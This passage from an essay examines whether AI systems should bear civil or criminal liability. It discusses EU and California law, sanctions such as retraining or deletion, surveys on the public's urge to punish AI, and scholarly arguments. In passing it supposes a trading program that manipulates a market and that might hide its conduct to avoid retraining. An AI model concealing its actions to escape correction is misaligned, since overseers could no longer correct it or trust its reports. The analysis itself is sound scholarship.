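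In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue those persons. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant had caused the damage. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, published in October 2025, includes this directive. The Commission had earlier cited "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states as its reason, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The withdrawal left victims without that help in proving their claims and did not bring electronic persons any closer.

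The EU did complete its reform of product liability law, which makes producers pay for damage from defective products. It published the new Product Liability Directive in November 2024, according to Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, and the rules apply from 9 December 2026. Herbosch describes the spread of AI systems as a significant reason for the reform.

California does not let defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to state law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state assembly passed the final bill by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help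 ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

The law does not make developers strictly liable. They may still present other defences, including evidence that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. A developer might therefore revive the autonomy argument in another form by saying that nobody could have predicted what the system would do. This may not help much. Herbosch points out that tort law requires only that the general type of harm was foreseeable, and with current AI it usually is.

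Idaho and Utah have ruled out the alternative altogether, with statutes that forbid legal personhood for AI.

These laws show what legislators prefer, but they do not answer Hage's empirical question. No legislature seems to have made an AI system pay damages, so there are no results to compare. Existing law also has gaps. For example, product liability in the United States does not cover purely economic losses, according to Herbosch, so traders misled by a trading program would have to rely on other rules. A legislature could close this gap by extending the maker's liability.

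It would be harder to get compensation from the maker or user if nobody could find them or if neither had any money. Suppose the trading program has earned €1 million in its own account, and nobody can trace the person who started it. A judgment against the program could then compensate the traders when a judgment against a human could not, if the court could reach the account.

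## Would punishing an AI system serve the purposes of criminal law?

Hage's general test has to be applied to criminal law too, because he offers no separate theory of punishing machines. To pass the test, a conviction would have to influence the AI system, influence other agents or satisfy the public. Compensation is a weak reason to convict an AI system, since victims can claim damages without a conviction.

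### Four possible sanctions

Suppose a prosecutor charges the trading program with market manipulation for its misleading orders, and a court finds it guilty. The court could fine the program, restrict what it may do, or order it retrained or deleted.

A fine might deter a program that has its own money and goals, but it does little to prevent repetition, because the same program can return to the market with less money. A civil court or a market regulator could take the same sum. For a human trader, a criminal record adds to the punishment, because employers and friends may avoid someone who has one. A record would harm a program only if other traders refused to deal with it, and a regulator's warning might be enough to make them refuse.

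Retraining an AI system is the most direct way to stop it from repeating an offence. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, accepts that reprogramming, retraining and special supervision could improve a robot's behaviour. But a maker who learns of a fault can retrain the program immediately, without waiting for a verdict. The prospect of retraining would deter the program only if retraining interfered with its goals, and then the program would also have a reason to hide what it had done.

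The court could instead bar the program from the market for six months, or require a human to approve its orders. Either restriction would make the program less likely to repeat its conduct while the restriction lasted. An exchange can impose such restrictions under its own rules, much as the monitoring program in the simulated market suspended firms without a trial.

Deletion is the most drastic sanction, and the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy treats it as the machine's equivalent of the death penalty. It works only if the court deletes the right thing. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a review of research on the public's desire to punish AI, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) ask what "the accused" would be when a system is distributed or exists in several versions. If the firm runs forty copies of the program, deleting the one that placed the orders leaves thirty-nine that would do the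 same. Withdrawing all forty is a product recall, which does not require a criminal court.

Deletion would also deprive the firm of a valuable program, which might make other firms more careful. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, whose work Ungless and colleagues discuss, accept that punishing AI could discourage others from developing similar products. They still consider its drawbacks too great, and would rather designate a "responsible person" who is liable for the system's crimes. A fine on the firm could also vary with the seriousness of the offence, whereas the cost of deletion depends on what the software is worth.

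None of these practical effects requires a conviction. A conviction would add formal condemnation, which is worthwhile under Hage's test only if it changes how others behave or gives people some satisfaction.

### Would punishment satisfy the public?

Hage expects punishing AI systems to bring little satisfaction, because most people do not see autonomous agents as real agents. Bryson's exception, the wish to tax programs that earn money, has little relevance to criminal law, because a tax does not condemn anyone and would also apply to programs that had done nothing wrong. But that wish suggests that people may want a machine to pay without thinking of it as a person.

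Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, studied whether people want to punish AI. They recruited 3,315 US residents online and gave each a description of an offence in medicine or in war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. Participants rated how responsible the offender was, how much punishment it should get and how aware it was of its actions. Before reading about a machine, participants said whether they thought punishing one would deter it, reform it or achieve retribution, and whether machines should be allowed to own assets or have some physical independence. The researchers regard assets as a precondition for civil liability and physical independence as one for criminal liability.

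| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (0 to 3) | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment (0 to 3) | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness (0 to 3) | 0.54 | 1.92 |
| Punishment would deter it (−2 to 2) | −0.75 | not asked |
| Punishment would achieve retribution (−2 to 2) | −0.89 | not asked |
| Punishment would reform it (−2 to 2) | 0.55 | not asked |
| Should be able to own assets (−2 to 2) | −0.96 | not asked |
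| Should have physical independence (−2 to 2) | −0.55 | not asked |

A second study, with a demographically representative sample of 244 people, gave similar results. Participants wanted more punishment for autonomous machines than for supervised ones, but about the same for robots as for programs without a body.

Hage seems to be right that people do not regard machines as agents like themselves, since participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they did. But many wanted to punish them anyway. The average does not show how much participants disagreed. The standard deviation of the punishment ratings for machines was 1.28, and it would have been about 1.12 if participants had chosen the four possible answers equally often, so many of them must have chosen the extremes. Lima and colleagues mention that a significant number wanted no punishment at all.

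Wanting to punish a machine is also different from being satisfied after someone punishes it. On average, participants did not expect punishment to achieve retribution, the purpose closest to the satisfaction Hage has in mind. They were more hopeful about reform, and the researchers suggest that reform may be crucial to the desire to punish. But their own data are evidence against this, since the desire to punish had almost no correlation with expecting reform (−0.02) and a larger one with expecting deterrence (0.34) or retribution (0.28).

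In an experiment that Ungless and colleagues describe, participants discovered that a computer program had given them an unfair share of a fund, and they gave up some of their own reward so that the program would get less. They later recognised that money meant nothing to it. Their response looks like a desire for retribution, but perhaps one that people would lose on reflection. Deleting an AI system might also fail to satisfy this desire, since earlier research found that people do not see being turned off as inherently harmful.

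In a later survey, reported in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI system. Kneer and Christen asked about wrongness and responsibility but not punishment, so the survey does not show whether people would want a court to convict the AI pilot. Still, people who find the act just as wrong when an AI system commits it may well expect somebody to answer for it.

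That somebody could be the maker or user. The participants in the American study also thought that the people and companies behind the machine deserved punishment. Lima and colleagues leave open whether punishing the manufacturer would reduce the desire to punish the machine. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan doubts that victims can choose to take satisfaction from the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. If she is right, punishing the machine might satisfy victims in a way that punishing its maker cannot. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Ungless and colleagues say there is little research on the public's desire to punish AI.

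Satisfying this desire could also do harm. The philosopher John Danaher warns of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a machine but nobody deserves it. As Kneer and Christen explain, people might blame a programmer who took every precaution, or companies might steer the blame towards the robot. Punishing the machine could protect the careful programmer, but it could also satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded an investigation of a careless one. Hage would have to weigh the harm that careless makers go on to cause against the public's satisfaction.

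### Would the law stay on paper?

Brożek and Jakubiec think that liability for machines would remain "law in books" and never become "law in action". Courts and citizens can apply a law only if they understand it, and they understand responsibility through everyday ideas such as belief, intention and free will. Brożek and Jakubiec imagine a party of strict materialists that wins an election and removes these ideas from the criminal code. The new code would define an offence by raised blood pressure in certain parts of the brain instead of by intention. Nobody would be able to follow such a law, even if the science were flawless.

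Brożek and Jakubiec argue that machines do not fit these everyday ideas either. Their example is Mr. Y, an intelligent and likeable man who helps his friends and behaves with dignity when his employer mistreats him. His friends then learn that he is an android whose algorithms calculate the right reaction to every social situation. Brożek and Jakubiec expect most people to stop sympathising with him, because he feels no pain, and to stop being grateful, because his help required no sacrifice. They also expect people to stop blaming him, just as nobody blames a falling stone for injuring a passer-by.

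This is a prediction about what people would do, and the evidence is mixed. The low awareness ratings support it, but the participants who gave them knew they were judging machines, and many still wanted punishment. In another study, which Ungless and colleagues cite, participants agreed that a robot knew its action would cause harm, and did not mean "knew" only as a metaphor. People's everyday ideas about machines may be less settled than the example of Mr. Y assumes.

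Waltermann replies that nobody has yet established whether such a law would fail in practice, and guesses that it could work, because people readily explain behaviour by beliefs and goals and because the law influences how people see the world. If courts regularly convicted machines, people might come to find it normal. The American survey offers only slight support for this. Participants who were more willing to let machines own assets or have physical independence also wanted to punish them somewhat more, but the correlations were weak (0.11 and 0.21). They do not show that legal status would change people's attitudes.

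The objection matters under Hage's test, because a law that nobody applies does not influence or satisfy anyone. The objection also does not assume that anyone deserves punishment. It is weaker against particular measures, since officials can shut down a program without regarding it as an agent, although they can also do so without convicting it.

### Companies as a precedent

Many countries punish companies, which have no minds either. Brożek and Jakubiec deny that this is a precedent for machines, because there are always human beings behind a company. They report that in France and Poland a company can be convicted only if the court identifies a person who committed the act on the company's behalf. An autonomous machine's acts do not lead back to a human in the same way.

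This difference explains why convicting a company seems less strange, but Hage's test gives more weight to whether convictions work. Weigend explains why they might work for companies. If a court can convict a company whenever one of its employees must have caused the harm, the company has a strong reason to choose, train and supervise its staff properly. Its managers can respond to the threat of punishment, compensate victims and improve how the company operates. Weigend argues that today's robots can do none of these things.

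The experiments with fines suggest that this is too strong a claim about deterrence, since some language models did change their behaviour when a company faced a penalty. But the case for punishing humans or companies is still stronger, because they would bear the loss and can change how the robot behaves.

Weigend also objects that retributive punishment requires an offender who can in some way feel punished and connect the punishment to an earlier wrong. This objection depends on the view that punishment should give offenders what they deserve. Hage could answer that if a sanction improves the robot's behaviour, it does not matter whether the robot feels punished.

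Weigend's alternative is to extend the criminal liability of companies to harm caused by robots that they control and that operate for their benefit. Critics of corporate liability complain that fines hurt shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong, and Weigend concedes that the practice is based more on pragmatism than on consistent theory. Hage would have to count the harm to employees against corporate liability, but he would not object to the pragmatism. Countries that reject corporate criminal liability can seek similar effects by other means. According to Waltermann, companies can neither act nor be culpable under German law, so the authorities there use administrative penalties instead. They could deal with harm caused by a company's robots in the same way.

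### Does the offender have to understand the law?

Giannini (2023) identifies a different obstacle in the doctoral thesis *Criminal behavior and accountability of artificial intelligence systems*. Criminal law addresses those who can understand what an offence forbids and deliberately choose whether to obey, and Giannini argues that AI systems cannot yet do this. To hold them liable, people would have to either build machines that respond to legal norms or stop requiring offenders to be rational in this sense.

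Language models have reduced this obstacle, since several that Okamoto and colleagues tested responded to the wording of a rule and the size of a fine. Giannini might deny that these models understood the rule, but deterrence requires only that information about the rule and the penalty affects what the system does. So on Hage's test, the objection counts only against punishing systems that cannot use such information. If the objection is instead that it would be unfair to punish an offender who does not understand the law, it assumes that punishment must be deserved, or at least that a machine can be treated unfairly.

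Giannini also considers criminal liability for AI unnecessary as long as people do not treat AI systems as members of the community who are subject to the same rules. Hage expects punishing AI to give the public little satisfaction for a similar reason. People's attitudes could change as they get used to living and working with such systems.

In *Freedom of Will as a Prerequisite for Criminal Liability*, Fenyk (2026) rejects direct liability on more traditional grounds. Fenyk, a former vice-president of the Czech Constitutional Court, argues that guilt depends on consciousness and will, and that AI systems have neither. In reply to List's account of free will in machines, Fenyk says that such systems only imitate the human will. This argument is about culpability, so it is irrelevant to Hage's test if Hage is right that nobody deserves punishment. Fenyk's practical proposal, criminal liability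 for the people who create, control and monitor AI systems, does not depend on the culpability argument. Someone who cares only about consequences could support it because those people can prevent the harm.

The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI crime* project combines culpability with deterrence. It treats AI agents as capable of committing crimes intentionally but, like young children, not culpable and so not punishable. Unlike with children, people can intervene in how AI agents make decisions before anything happens. The project proposes building in a compliance mechanism, such as a "deterrence formula" based on the economics of crime, and punishing only the humans who fail to install it or who delegate carelessly. The mechanism resembles the check in Hage's careful program. If the formula adds a penalty to the agent's calculations, it may deter the agent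 even though no court ever punishes the agent.

### A case for punishing machines

Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder make what Weigend considers probably the most sophisticated argument so far for holding robots criminally liable. In their view, criminal law responds when someone weakens a norm by failing to meet society's expectations of its members. A conviction confirms that the norm still holds, even if the offender feels nothing. Hage could accept this as a way of influencing other agents. But the argument applies to robots only once people have such expectations of them, which Simmler and Markwalder themselves see as a future development.

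Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, defends punishing future military robots that can learn from moral criticism. Such a robot would have "machine guilt", Cogley's term for an internal state that registers that an act was wrong and how serious it was, and causes the robot to revise its later choices. The robot would not feel pain, but Cogley thinks it could deserve blame, which Hage would deny. Most of Cogley's reasons for punishing it, however, concern consequences. If punishing humans deters crime, restores trust, expresses condemnation and teaches others what not to do, punishing robots could do the same.

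Cogley admits that if punishment must by definition harm the offender, a robot that nothing can harm cannot, strictly speaking, be punished. He therefore proposes something similar, which is to destroy or disable the robot in a way that expresses condemnation. Because the robot does not suffer, this is easier to justify than punishing a human. A utilitarian has good reason to agree, since the suffering of offenders is one of the main harms criminal law causes. If a court convicted the wrong robot, its owner would bear most of the loss.

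Cogley cites an experiment as evidence that people would respond to robots in the right way. A robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly insisted that the players had not found enough items to win. Afterwards, 65% of participants held Robovie accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. The experimenters were secretly controlling the robot, though most participants thought it was acting on its own. The result makes it plausible that people would blame a robot, but blaming it for misjudging a game is very different from wanting it to face a criminal trial.

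Cogley's robots also seem to need punishment less than humans do. A robot with machine guilt already corrects itself when people criticise it, and a robot that has been destroyed learns nothing. Cogley answers that punishment provides additional information that other robots can learn from too. But an army that knows what went wrong could send the correction directly to all its robots.

Trust and condemnation are harder to achieve with a software update. After a robot bombs surrendering soldiers, their families may want a public body to establish what happened and declare that it was wrong. A trial of the robot could do that, but so could a public inquiry, which could also examine the decisions of the commander who sent the robot and the company that built it.
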